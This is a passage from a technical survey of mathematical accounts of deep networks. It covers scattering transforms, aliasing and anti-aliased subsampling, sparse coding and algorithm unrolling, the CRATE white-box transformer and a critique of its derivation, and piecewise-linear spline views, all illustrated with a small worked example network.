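Suppose a deformation moves each point u of an image by τ(u) pixels and turns the image x into x′. Mallat had proved that the coefficients then change by a limited amount:

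‖S(x′) − S(x)‖ ≤ C m ‖x‖ (max|τ| / 2^J + max|∇τ|),

where C is a constant and m is the highest order in use. The formula leaves out a term that is negligible for smooth deformations. The first part of the bracket compares the largest movement with the width of the averaging window. The second measures how unevenly the points move, which is to say how much the image stretches. In a pure shift, all points move equally and the second part is zero. With a window of 8 pixels, a shift of one pixel contributes 1/8 to the bracket. A stretch of 2% contributes 0.02 through the second part.

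An image can be written as a sum of plain waves, called its Fourier components. The amplitudes of these waves also stay the same when the image shifts, but a small stretch can change them a lot. A stretch of about 1% turns a wave with 100 cycles across the image into one with 99, which is a different component. A wavelet responds to a band of neighbouring frequencies, so the same stretch hardly changes its response.

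The theorem limits the change in the coefficients, not in the recommendation. A classifier trained on the coefficients can still give two nearly identical images different labels if its decision boundary runs between them.

### How much fixed filters can replace

Bruna and Mallat trained only a standard classifier on top of the fixed transform. Trained on all 60,000 MNIST training images of handwritten digits, it misclassified 0.43% of the test images, compared with 0.53% for a convolutional network with learned filters. With 300 training images, a simpler classifier on the same transform misclassified 4.7%, compared with 7.18% for the network. On photographs of 61 materials, such as fabrics, second-order coefficients reduced the error from 0.5% to 0.2%.

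These tasks suit the method. Handwritten digits differ mostly by small shifts and distortions, which the transform handles by design. Photographs of objects also vary in their parts and backgrounds, which no fixed set of wavelets accounts for. *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification* (2014) reported that the original transform was not powerful enough for two standard sets of object pictures. Adding wavelets that act across rotation angles brought accuracy to about the level of features learned without labels. Bruna and Mallat had suggested using scattering for the first two layers and learning the later ones.

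Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*, tried a version of this on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They kept the scattering transform fixed, learned a dictionary of 2,048 atoms for its coefficients, and gave the classifier the resulting sparse code for each image patch. The table gives the percentage of test images whose correct label was the first guess or among the first five. Every row except the last used the same type of classifier.

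| What the classifier receives | First guess | First five |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering coefficients only | 42.0 | 65.3 |
| Scattering, then three ordinary learned layers | 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Scattering, then a learned dictionary | 59.2 | 81.0 |
| AlexNet's learned convolutional layers | 56.5 | 79.1 |
| ResNet-152, for comparison | – | 94.1 |

Fixed wavelets and one learned dictionary can therefore replace all of AlexNet's convolutional layers. But they are much less accurate than ResNet-152, an image classifier already well established in 2019. The correct label was missing from the top five predictions for 19% of images with the dictionary and 5.9% with ResNet-152.

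The substitution didn't reduce the number of learned parameters either. The dictionary has about half a million, and a learned step that compresses the scattering coefficients has another 3.5 million, compared with 2.5 million in AlexNet's convolutional layers. The advantage is that one can state what each part computes. Most of the improvement comes from the dictionary, since replacing the learned compression with a standard statistical one lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, while removing the sparse code lowered it by almost 16.

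Zarka and colleagues also let training adjust a set of weights independently of the dictionary, although the theory ties the two together. The share of images whose correct label was among the network's top five predictions rose to 83.7%, but the layers no longer computed a sparse code. The rendering model involved the same choice between keeping the weights consistent with the theory and training them freely to improve accuracy.

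A successful substitution shows that wavelets are good enough for part of a task. AlexNet's trained layers may still compute something else, because different descriptions of an image can support equally accurate classifiers. The evidence from scattering is therefore indirect on the first of the four tests.

### Learned weights as random draws

*A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) treats the trained weights of each unit in a layer as a random draw from a distribution that all units in the layer share. The network learns this distribution during training. In the simplest version of the model, the distribution is Gaussian and is described by its covariance, a table that records how the weights vary together.

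Suppose a layer has 1,000 units with two inputs each, and every unit's weights are a random multiple of (−1, 1). One unit might have (−0.3, 0.3) and another (1.2, −1.2). The covariance of the weights shows that the layer responds only to the difference between its inputs. A new set of 1,000 random multiples would change every unit, but the layer would pass almost the same information to the next layer. If trained networks are like this, explaining units one at a time wastes effort, and the features worth naming are the main directions of the covariance.

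The rainbow paper found that trained networks typically have covariances with few important directions, which fits the model. The paper also notes that the Gaussian version appears too restrictive to describe all trained networks. In tests, that version holds approximately for architectures that build in prior knowledge and restrict what training can change, such as those with fixed wavelets.

Engineers also still build fixed filters into networks when data are limited. Tarafdar (2026), in *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels*, reports that an encoder made of such filters raised accuracy on a small set of sound recordings from 22% to 82%. Tarafdar's 4.52-million-parameter network for brain scans had an overlap score of 0.98 out of 1 for separating brain from skull, but only 0.60 for lesions.

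### What goes wrong when a network drops samples

A scattering network averages its responses before it reduces the number of positions. Many ordinary networks skip the averaging and keep only every second response in several layers to save computation. Engineers call this subsampling, or using a stride of 2.

According to the sampling theorem, a set of samples determines a signal only if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. Waves with frequencies above half the sampling rate appear in the samples as slower waves. This effect is called aliasing, and it is why wheels in films can seem to spin backwards. For example, keeping every second sample of the fastest alternation, (1, −1, 1, −1), gives (1, 1), a constant. Shifting the signal by one sample first gives (−1, −1) instead.

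The example network has no subsampling, but we can add it. Suppose the network keeps only the first and third responses after the ReLU.

| Step | Trace (0, 0, 3, 1) | Shifted trace (0, 3, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Responses after the ReLU | (0, 2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Keep the first and third | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Maximum | 0 | 2 |
| Score | −1 | 1 |
| Recommendation | no referral | refer |

The patient loses the referral because the jump fell on a position that the network skips. The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur the responses before dropping any. With weights (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and zeros beyond the ends, the two traces' responses become (0.5, 1, 0.5) and (1, 0.5, 0). Keeping the first and third responses gives maxima of 0.5 and 1, so the gap between the maxima shrinks from 2 to 0.5.

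The blur also lowers both maxima, so neither patient gets a referral if the final step still subtracts 1. The rest of the network has to adapt. If the final step subtracts 0.4 instead, the scores are 0.1 and 0.6, and both patients get a referral. The recommendation still depends on position for jumps between 1.8 and 2.6, whereas without the blur it depended on position for every jump larger than 2.

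### How often one pixel changes the label

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured the effect in six trained image classifiers, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They shifted images by one pixel, a change people could not see. In one test they moved a square crop taken from each photograph. In another they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it.

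The networks' first guess changed for 5% to 14% of images in the cropping test. With the black background, it changed for 11% to 29%, depending on the network and the software package it came from. Azulay and Weiss applied the same small shift to every image, rather than searching for shifts that would change the guess, as an attacker would.

They also worked out when a network is safe from this. Write r(x) for a filter's response at position x, and xᵢ for the positions that remain after subsampling. Suppose the kept responses determine all the others by interpolation, so that r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ) for some fixed function B. Adding up over all positions gives

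Σₓ r(x) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ),

where K is the sum of the values of B. A shift of the image moves the responses but leaves their total over all positions unchanged. The total over the kept positions is therefore unchanged as well. Several modern networks average over positions at the end, so their outputs would ignore shifts if the condition held. By the sampling theorem, it holds only when the responses contain no frequencies that are too high for the samples.

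The theory also predicts that shifts by a multiple of the total subsampling factor should leave the output unchanged. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, found this pattern in a trained network. Every layer before the first subsampling followed shifts of the image exactly. After it, layers did so only for shifts by an even number of pixels, and each further subsampling doubled the required multiple. This pattern follows from the architecture, so a network with random weights would show it too. How much the output changes for other shifts depends on training, which is why the percentages from trained networks are important.

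An experiment with small pictures gives the clearest evidence that subsampling makes networks sensitive to shifts. Azulay and Weiss trained two similar networks on CIFAR10, one with subsampling and one without. Both classified about 80% of the pictures correctly, but the one without subsampling gave the same answer for every shift of a picture. Removing subsampling takes too much computation for large photographs.

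### Zhang's repair

Many networks combine max pooling with subsampling. Zhang separated the two operations and put a blur between them. In his example, the signal is (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1). Taking the maximum of each pair gives (0, 1, 0, 1), but shifting the signal by one sample first gives (1, 1, 1, 1). With the blur, the result is (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) before the shift and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75) after it. The same change works for convolutions with a stride.

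Zhang then trained well-known networks on ImageNet with the blur in place. The blur filter has the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, divided by their sum. Consistency in the table is the percentage of cases in which two shifted copies of an image get the same label.

| Network | Consistency without blur | Consistency with blur | Accuracy without blur | Accuracy with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.18 | 82.51 | 56.55 | 56.58 |
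| ResNet18 | 85.11 | 88.25 | 69.74 | 71.38 |
| ResNet50 | 89.20 | 91.31 | 76.16 | 77.04 |
| MobileNetv2 | 86.50 | 87.79 | 71.88 | 72.50 |

For comparison, going from ResNet50 to ResNet101, which has twice as many layers, raises consistency by only 0.6 points. The blur adds no learned parameters. It also reduced ResNet50's error on images with noise, fog and other damage from 60.6% to 58.1%, though it was not designed for this.

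This is a repair in the sense of the third test, because a general theory identified the faulty step and changing that step improved networks already in use. The improvement was modest: ResNet50 gave two shifted copies of an image different labels in 10.8% of cases before the repair and 8.7% after it, so about four fifths of the disagreements remained.

The theory didn't predict the gain in accuracy. Blurring removes information, and Zhang had expected it might do harm. He suggests that it acts as regularisation, a restriction that stops a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data, but leaves the details to future work. Accuracy didn't always improve. On CIFAR10, for a network already trained on shifted copies, the strongest blur raised consistency from 96.6% to 98.8% but lowered accuracy on shifted pictures from 93.8% to 93.2%.

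Zhang also let training adjust the blur. Accuracy stayed the same, but consistency dropped from 98.4% to 97.3% with a filter of length five. Ordinary training rewards correct labels but doesn't separately reward giving shifted copies the same label, so it can undo some of the consistency gained from the blur.

### Why shifts still change the answer

Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's repaired networks with their own methods. When they shrank the photograph and placed it on a background, a one-pixel shift still changed the top prediction about 15% of the time. They attribute this to the activation functions. In a purely linear system, a blur removes high frequencies permanently, but a ReLU can reintroduce them.

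Their example starts with a single response of 1. Blurring it with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keeping every second value gives (0, 4, 4, 0). If the response starts one position earlier, the result is (1, 6, 1, 0). Both add up to 8, so the shift has not yet changed the total. But adding a bias of −5 and applying a ReLU reduces the first signal to all zeros and leaves a response of 1 in the second. Whether a blurred network is stable under shifts therefore depends on the weights and biases it learns.

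Aliasing also doesn't explain why some photographs are much more fragile than others. Networks usually train on randomly placed crops, so they see many shifted copies and could learn to ignore shifts. Azulay and Weiss found that they do, but only for images like those in the training set. Almost all ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers, for instance, show the dog's face close up and in the centre. For typical images, a one-pixel shift almost never changed the label. For the least typical images, it changed the label nearly 30% of the time, and up to 20% of the time even in the repaired networks. Both explanations seem to be needed, because subsampling makes the errors possible and training suppresses them only on familiar images.

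Others have criticised the blur itself. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) points out that a short blur weakens high frequencies without removing them, and proposes a pooling step that removes them completely. One such step is provably stable under shifts, but several in a row, as in a deep network, may not be. *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function* (2021) found more high-frequency energy in deeper layers, including those of a network with a blur like Zhang's. It therefore uses stronger blurs there, along with an activation function with a built-in blur.

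Aliasing alone does not determine accuracy, since filters with a sharper cut-off can do worse. *WaveCNet* (2021) uses wavelets for the subsampling step. Its best wavelet gave ResNet18 an accuracy of 71.62% on ImageNet, slightly more than Zhang's blur did. But among the Daubechies wavelets, whose longer filters cut off more sharply, accuracy fell from 71.48% with a short filter to 68.74% with a long one. These filters are asymmetric, which may be part of the reason.

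Vision transformers have since displaced convolutional networks in much of image recognition. They cut an image into square patches and treat each patch like a word. This amounts to sliding filters across the image in steps of a whole patch, so they subsample at the very first step. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes them as even more sensitive to shifts than convolutional networks. It extends the signal-processing repair to them, using a form of attention without the softmax, and aims for stability even under shifts by a fraction of a pixel. A camera or a patient rarely moves by a whole number of pixels, but earlier repairs for vision transformers had not dealt with fractional shifts.

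## Layers as steps of a sparse-coding algorithm

Zarka and colleagues built a classifier on fixed wavelets and gave its final stage a sparse code. An algorithm finds such a code by repeating one step many times, and that step has almost the same form as a layer of a deep network. Some researchers therefore interpret the layers of existing networks as steps of a sparse-coding algorithm. Others build a network out of the algorithm's steps, so they know in advance what each layer is for.

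### One layer as one step

Let x be a signal, D a dictionary with the atoms as its columns, and γ the code, which lists the weight of each atom. Sparse coding looks for the code with the lowest cost

½‖x − Dγ‖² + ξ(|γ₁| + |γ₂| + …).

The first part is half the squared error of the reconstruction Dγ. The second part is a penalty on the size of the code, scaled by ξ, which pushes weights that contribute little to exactly zero. In what follows, the weights must also be nonnegative.

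Iterative thresholding lowers the cost by repeating the update

γ ← ReLU(γ + ηDᵀ(x − Dγ) − ηξ).

The difference x − Dγ is the part of the signal that the code doesn't yet reproduce. Multiplying by Dᵀ compares this remainder with every atom. The update, with step size η, raises the weights of atoms that match the remainder, subtracts ηξ from every weight and sets negative results to zero. If the code starts at zero and η is 1, the first update is ReLU(Dᵀx − ξ), which is a layer with the atoms as its filters and −ξ as its bias.

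The example network computes exactly this update if the atoms are the three shifts of (−1, 1) and the penalty ξ is 1. The bias of −1, which came from the length of the template in the rendering model, now comes from the penalty on using an atom. For the trace (0, 0, 3, 1), the network's activations after the ReLU are (0, 2, 0), but the best code is (0, 1, 0). The network selects the right atom but gives it twice the right weight. Both codes leave a squared error of 6, so the extra weight increases the penalty without reducing the error. The table shows the results of repeating the update with two different step sizes.

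| Updates | Code, step size 1 | Cost | Code, step size 1/4 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 5 | (0, 0, 0) | 5 |
| 1 | (0, 2, 0) | 5 | (0, 0.5, 0) | 4.25 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | 7 | (0, 0.75, 0) | 4.06 |
| 3 | (0, 3, 0) | 8 | (0, 0.875, 0) | 4.02 |

With a step size of 1/4, each update halves the distance to the best code, where the objective equals 4. With a step size of 1, the updates overshoot and the objective rises. For this dictionary, the updates converge only if the step size is below about 0.59. Stacking more copies of the example network's layer would therefore not solve the sparse-coding problem, even though a single copy looks like a step towards the solution.

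Solving the sparse-coding problem exactly can also change who gets a referral. For the steady climb (0, 2, 4, 6), the network's activations are (1, 1, 1), while the best code is (1.5, 2, 1.5). The climb needs large weights on all three atoms because neighbouring atoms partly cancel. The largest weight in the best code is 2 for the climb and 1 for the sudden jump, so the climb ranks higher, unlike in the network. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the cardiologist is looking for.

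### Codes of codes

Each layer of a deep network encodes the output of the layer before it, so a theory of depth has to explain why a code should itself be encoded. Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, proposed a model of signals that gives a reason. They assume that a signal is a sparse combination of atoms from a dictionary, x = D₁γ₁, that the code γ₁ is itself a sparse combination of atoms from a second dictionary, γ₁ = D₂γ₂, and so on. The signal is then also a combination of larger patterns, x = D₁D₂γ₂, which they call molecules. Each dictionary contains small filters repeated at every position.

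The simplest way to recover the codes is to apply one threshold after another:

γ̂₁ = ReLU(D₁ᵀx − β₁), γ̂₂ = ReLU(D₂ᵀγ̂₁ − β₂).

This is the forward pass of a convolutional network without pooling. The formulas match for any filters, provided that no bias is positive. A positive bias would reward the use of an atom instead of penalizing it, so checking the signs of a trained network's biases shows which units don't fit this interpretation.

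The theorems of Papyan and colleagues go further than the identity. They state when the forward pass recovers the codes that generated the signal. One condition concerns the mutual coherence μ, the largest overlap between two different atoms, which is the absolute value of their product when both have length 1. Another concerns s, the largest number of active atoms that touch any one patch of the signal. If s < ½(1 + 1/μ) at every layer, only one set of codes this sparse can explain the signal. For the forward pass to find the right atoms, a stricter condition has to hold:

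s < ½(1 + r/μ) − ε/(μγ_max).

Here γ_max is the largest weight in the true code, r is the smallest non-zero weight divided by the largest, and ε is the error that reaches the layer, measured on the worst patch. With a suitable threshold, the layer then activates exactly the right atoms, and the errors in their weights stay below a known bound.

Neighbouring atoms in the example network have an overlap of 0.5, so s must be less than 1.5, which allows one active atom. The stricter condition then requires the noise to be less than a quarter of that atom's weight. The trace (0, 0, 3, 1) is far from meeting this condition, because whatever size we assume for the rise, some pair of neighbouring samples leaves a remainder at least 0.7 times the weight. The forward pass still chooses the right atom because the theorem covers the worst possible noise, and the noise in this trace is less harmful.

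Ordinary networks have trouble meeting even the milder condition. A first layer might have 64 filters that each cover 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers. The Welch bound implies that some pair of these filters must overlap by at least 0.147, however the network is trained. The condition then allows at most three active atoms per patch, out of about 1,600 activations that can touch it (64 filters at 25 positions). The codes might still be recoverable when the condition fails, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

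The theorem also differs in other ways from the networks it is meant to explain. Papyan and colleagues prove it for a threshold that keeps large negative values, which the ReLU would remove, and they leave out pooling. They tested the theory on signals generated to satisfy the model. In that experiment, the first layer's only filter was a wavelet whose shifted copies had a coherence of 0.000244, which allows about 2,000 active atoms per patch. These experiments show that the theory is consistent, but don't establish that photographs or trained filters satisfy its assumptions.

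Even without noise, the single threshold at each layer of the forward pass gets the weights wrong, as in the example network, and it can miss weak atoms next to strong ones. If the coherence is 0.1 and the weakest active atom has a fifth of the weight of the strongest, the forward-pass theorem allows only one active atom per patch. Papyan and colleagues propose solving the full sparse-coding problem at every layer, which they call layered basis pursuit. At the same coherence and without noise, this recovers the exact codes with up to five active atoms per patch, whatever their relative weights.

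When the input is noisy, the guarantee weakens quickly with depth. Each layer multiplies the error bound for layered basis pursuit by 7.5 times the square root of the number of active atoms in a patch. With four active atoms, that is a factor of 15 per layer, or 3,375 after three layers. Papyan and colleagues suggest that analyzing random noise instead of the worst case might give a better result.

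### Learned unrolling

Solving a full problem at every layer takes many updates. In 2010, Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun showed that training could reduce the number. They wrote out a fixed number of updates as the layers of a network, which is called unrolling, and let training choose the weights. The update has a convenient form for this:

γ ← ReLU(Wx + Sγ − θ), with W = ηDᵀ, S = I − ηDᵀD and θ = ηξ,

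where I is the table that leaves a code unchanged. In the original algorithm, D, η and ξ determine all three quantities. In the trained version, W, S and θ are free. *Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2023) describes the general recipe: each iteration of an algorithm becomes a layer, the algorithm's parameters become the layer's parameters, and training on examples sets them all together.

The example network shows how training can save steps. With a step size of 1/2, a single update takes the trace (0, 0, 3, 1) to its best code, (0, 1, 0), as it does for every trace whose best code has one active atom. Training on such traces could therefore find weights that need only one layer. For the steady climb, the same layer produces (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), far below the best code of (1.5, 2, 1.5). A learned shortcut may fail on signals unlike those in the training set, while the slow algorithm converges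 for every signal.

Monga, Li and Eldar (2019), in *Algorithm Unrolling*, review applications in imaging, vision and speech, and present unrolling as a remedy for two problems of deep networks, their lack of interpretability and their need for very large training sets. Medical image reconstruction makes the first advantage easy to see. A magnetic resonance scanner measures Fourier components of a slice of the body, and a fast scan records only some of them. If x is the picture, y the measurements and A the calculation that turns a picture into the measurements it would produce, one unrolled layer can compute

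x ← T(x + ηAᵀ(y − Ax)).

The part inside the brackets moves the picture towards agreement with the scanner's measurements. T then removes whatever looks like noise, for instance by thresholding the picture's wavelet coefficients. Engineers take A from the physics of the machine and can learn T through training. Every layer produces a picture that a radiologist can look at, and anyone can calculate how far it disagrees with the measurements.

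Comparing a picture with the measurements cannot distinguish between pictures that fit them equally well. Suppose a scan of two pixels records only their sum, which is 4. The pictures (4, 0) and (2, 2) both fit, so the choice between them depends entirely on T. If T was trained on healthy patients, it could smooth away a small bright lesion, and the comparison would not reveal the error.

### An objective for transformers

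Unrolling an algorithm requires an objective for the algorithm to optimize, such as a loss defined on a code. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) proposed one for transformers in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*. The group, which includes Yi Ma of the University of California, Berkeley, calls its network CRATE and describes it as a "white box", meaning that every operation has a stated mathematical purpose.

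Let Z be a table with a column of d numbers for each of N tokens, the pieces of text or image patches that a transformer works on. The coding rate estimates how much storage the tokens need at a precision of ε:

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/Nε²) ZᵀZ).

The determinant, det, is large when the tokens are long and point in many different directions. Yu and colleagues also assume K subspaces, each a small set of p directions. They project the tokens onto every subspace in turn and add up the coding rates of the projections to get a second quantity, Rᶜ. The network should then maximise the sparse rate reduction,

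R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ × (the number of non-zero entries in Z).

The tokens should be spread out as a whole, take few bits to store within the subspaces, and be mostly zeros. An example with two tokens of two numbers each shows how the terms interact. The subspaces are the two axes, ε² is ½ and λ is 0.1.

| Tokens | R − Rᶜ | Non-zero entries | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.41 | 2 | 0.21 |
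| (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) | 0.41 | 4 | 0.01 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 0.26 | 2 | 0.06 |
| (0.71, 0.71) twice | 0.11 | 4 | −0.29 |

The best arrangement puts the tokens on different axes. Turning the pair by 45 degrees would leave the rates unchanged here, but it would be worse because it would have more non-zero entries.

### From the objective to a layer

CRATE alternates between two steps. The first lowers Rᶜ, which is roughly the number of bits needed to encode the token representations using a set of low-dimensional subspaces, and it takes the form of an attention operation. The second reduces the number of non-zero entries in the representations while keeping R, the bits needed to encode them without those subspaces, high. It takes the form of a thresholding operation.

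To lower Rᶜ, a layer can move the tokens a small distance against its slope. If U_k holds the directions of subspace k and c stands for p/Nε², the slope is

c Σ U_kU_kᵀZ(I + cG_k)⁻¹,

where the sum runs over the subspaces. G_k is a table of matching scores, the products of every pair of tokens after projection onto subspace k. Yu and colleagues simplify this in three ways. They replace the inverse (I + cG_k)⁻¹ with I − cG_k, which is accurate only when cG_k is small. They replace the scores in G_k with their softmax, so that each token draws mainly on tokens from its own subspace. And they assume that a token's projections add up to the token itself. A step of size κ then becomes

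Z ← (1 − κc)Z + κc² Σ U_kU_kᵀZ softmax(G_k).

The sum is an attention layer with one head for each subspace. This attention is restricted because the queries, keys and values all come from the same projection, whereas an ordinary transformer learns a separate weight matrix for each.

Yu and colleagues also motivate attention probabilistically, which connects this account with the graphical-model family. Suppose a token comes from one of several subspaces, with noise added, and the subspace is a latent variable. Under some assumptions, the best estimate of the clean token is the sum of its projections onto the subspaces, weighted by a softmax of their squared lengths. For the token (2, 1), with the axes as subspaces and a noise variance of 1, the weights are 0.82 and 0.18, and the estimate is about (1.64, 0.18), so the weaker component shrinks more.

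This estimate applies the softmax across subspaces, while Yu and colleagues' attention layer applies it across tokens. They call the difference minor, but it changes the result here. With only one token, every softmax in the attention layer equals 1, so the projections add up to (2, 1) again, without any denoising.

For the threshold, maximising R directly would require another expensive inverse. Yu and colleagues instead assume a dictionary D whose atoms hardly overlap. Rewriting the tokens as a code for D then leaves R almost unchanged, so the layer only has to make the code sparse. It performs one update of iterative thresholding:

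Z ← ReLU(Z + ηDᵀ(Z − DZ) − ηλ).

This sparse-coding step replaces the feed-forward layer. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous justification for choosing this form of sparse coding. In an appendix, they derive a similar step directly from the objective, but they assume that all tokens are orthogonal, which they expect to be true before training.

### Accuracy on ImageNet

Yu and colleagues trained CRATE in four sizes on ImageNet and compared it with two vision transformers (ViT). The table gives the accuracy of each model's first guess, in per cent.

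| Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.09 | 66.7 |
| CRATE-Small | 13.12 | 69.2 |
| CRATE-Base | 22.80 | 70.8 |
| CRATE-Large | 77.64 | 71.3 |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.72 | 71.5 |
| ViT-Small | 22.05 | 72.4 |

At about 22 million parameters, CRATE is 1.6 points behind ViT, which supports the claim that a derived architecture can come close to an engineered one. But the smallest ViT slightly outperforms the largest CRATE, which has more than 13 times as many parameters. More than tripling the size from CRATE-Base to CRATE-Large added only half a point.

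After Yu and colleagues trained the networks further on four smaller image sets, CRATE-Base and ViT-Small scored within half a point of each other on three of them. On the fourth, which contains pictures of pets, CRATE-Base scored 85.3% and ViT-Small scored 88.6%.

### Do the layers lower the objective?

Unlike an ordinary network, an unrolled network is designed so that every layer should improve a stated quantity. Yu and colleagues tested this prediction on ImageNet pictures with a trained CRATE-Small, measuring Rᶜ after each attention step and the share of non-zero entries after each threshold. Both fell through most of the layers, but the share of non-zero entries rose again in the last one. An untrained network did much worse, so they concluded that the layers learn through training to do what they were designed to do.

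Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found a flaw in the derivation. The simplified step multiplies the tokens Z by 1 − κc before adding the attention output. The layer that Yu and colleagues define omits this factor, the part of the step that shrinks the tokens, and adds the attention output directly to Z.

The effect is easy to see with one token of length 0.5 in one subspace, with c = 1 and κ = ½.

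| Version of the step | New length | Coding rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.5 | 0.112 |
| Exact slope | 0.3 | 0.043 |
| Inverse simplified | 0.3125 | 0.047 |
| Softmax added | 0.5 | 0.112 |
| Shrinking factor dropped | 0.75 | 0.223 |

The exact step compresses the token, but the final version doubles its coding rate. Hu and colleagues ran a larger test with 196 random tokens and 12 layers of random subspaces. There, too, Rᶜ increased at every attention step when measured with the same subspaces before and after.

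That test applied attention alone. The full CRATE also applies thresholds and rescales the tokens between steps, and either might undo the growth. Hu and colleagues trained complete networks on the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and measured the whole objective, for which lower values are better. Before training, the objective fell almost steadily through the first nine layers and rose in the last three. As training went on, it rose at nearly every layer. They suggest that the untrained network compresses too much and that training restores information needed to predict the labels.

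The two groups disagree about whether training makes the layers better or worse at their stated task. Part of the disagreement may come from what they measured. Yu and colleagues plotted Rᶜ and the number of non-zero entries separately and left out R, the term that rewards spread-out tokens. If R also fell, both of their curves could improve while the whole objective got worse. Each layer also has its own subspaces, so a drop in Rᶜ from one layer to the next could reflect the different subspaces used to measure it. The datasets differed too. A fair test would measure all three terms on the same trained network, before and after every step, with the subspaces held fixed.

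Hu and colleagues also tried to fix the attention step by reversing its sign, so that it actually compresses. The table compares four variants by the percentage of test images each classified correctly.

| Variant | Attention step | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C | As in the formula | 76.87 | 43.40 |
| CRATE-N | Sign reversed | 81.52 | 55.11 |
| CRATE-T | Output weights transposed | 85.49 | 60.59 |
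| CRATE | Output weights learned freely | 86.67 | 62.40 |

The repair improved accuracy by almost 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100, which is good evidence that the analysis had found a real fault. But the two variants below it in the table do better, and neither follows from the objective. Yu and colleagues used the last one in practice. Its output weights no longer have to match the subspaces that the rest of the layer uses. Discriminative relaxation freed the weights of the rendering model in the same way.

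The objective may still be useful as a measurement. Hu and colleagues trained 64 networks on CIFAR-10 to find which quantities predict the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error measure on new images and on its training images. Among networks of one width, the objective averaged over the layers had a rank correlation of 0.445 with the gap, the highest of all the measures they tried, so it ordered about 72% of pairs of networks correctly. The next best measure, based on how clearly a network separates the classes, ordered about 71% correctly. Adding the objective to the training goal raised CRATE's accuracy by only 0.12 points on each dataset.

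### Later white-box transformers

The longer version of the CRATE paper, *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction: Compression Is All There Is?* (2023), also reports that CRATE's internal representations have clearer meanings than those of ordinary transformers, and that these meanings are easier to extract. This could be true even if the layers don't lower the objective, since a sparse code with shared projections may be easier to interpret for other reasons.

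The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) repeats that each layer of CRATE consistently lowers the compression and sparsity measures. Yu and colleagues plotted the same two terms in 2023, so the result doesn't settle the dispute over the whole objective.

Other successors change the architecture. *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (2025) builds each layer as a step that denoises tokens lying near a set of subspaces, and omits feed-forward layers. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) extends this approach to training without labels, which suits coding rates because their formulas don't use labels either. It also surveys other models in the family. Among these, CRATE-α improves the sparse-coding step and handles large vision tasks better, and the Token Statistics Transformer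 derives a form of attention whose computing time grows in proportion to the number of tokens, whereas ordinary attention compares every pair. *Towards White-Box Deep Wireless Sensing* (2025) applies the CRATE approach to radio signals, which it argues are naturally sparse.

Researchers built all of these networks to follow a derivation. Hu and colleagues point out that the sparse rate reduction isn't properly defined for a standard transformer, because a transformer with separate queries, keys and values has no single set of subspaces to measure against. To look for sparse codes in existing language models, researchers instead use sparse autoencoders to fit a dictionary to the activations after training.

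## The network as a piecewise linear function

Unlike rendering models and sparse coding, Balestriero and Baraniuk's (2018) account in *Mad Max* needs no assumptions about the data, because it rests on the shape of the ReLU, which consists of two straight pieces. They prove that a network of such units is a spline, a function that uses a different formula in each region of the input space. Each formula is affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, so the network's whole calculation for any single input reduces to one such formula.

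### One formula for each region

The ReLU is the larger of two affine functions, 0 and z, and max pooling takes the largest of several. Balestriero and Baraniuk call such a maximum a max-affine spline. A chain of these layers is still affine in each region of the input space, but it may not be a single maximum, because a negative weight in a later layer turns a maximum into a minimum. If the later layers have no negative weights, the whole network is one max-affine spline. Patel and colleagues needed a similar condition for max pooling to pass on the right activation.

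The formula follows from replacing each ReLU by what it does to one particular input. For the network with two hidden layers in the first section, let Q₁ be a table with a 1 on the diagonal for every active unit of the first layer and zeros everywhere else, and let Q₂ be the same for the second layer. The output is then slope · x + offset, where

slope = W₃Q₂W₂Q₁W₁,

offset = W₃Q₂W₂Q₁b₁ + W₃Q₂b₂ + b₃.

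More layers make the products longer. The formula stays the same until some unit switches on or off, so the pattern of active units identifies the region. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that each region is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents, by writing the pattern as a list of linear inequalities.

In the example network, the trace (0, 0, 3, 1) activates only the second unit, and pooling selects it. That unit's weights on the four samples are (0, −1, 1, 0). The bias and the final subtraction contribute −1 each, so the formula is

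score = x₃ − x₂ − 2.

This formula explains the recommendation exactly. The network refers the patient because the third sample exceeds the second by more than 2, and small changes to the other samples make no difference. The formula also shows that the smallest change that removes the referral is to raise x₂ by 0.5 and lower x₃ by 0.5, a change of length √0.5, or about 0.71.

The whole network is equally simple:

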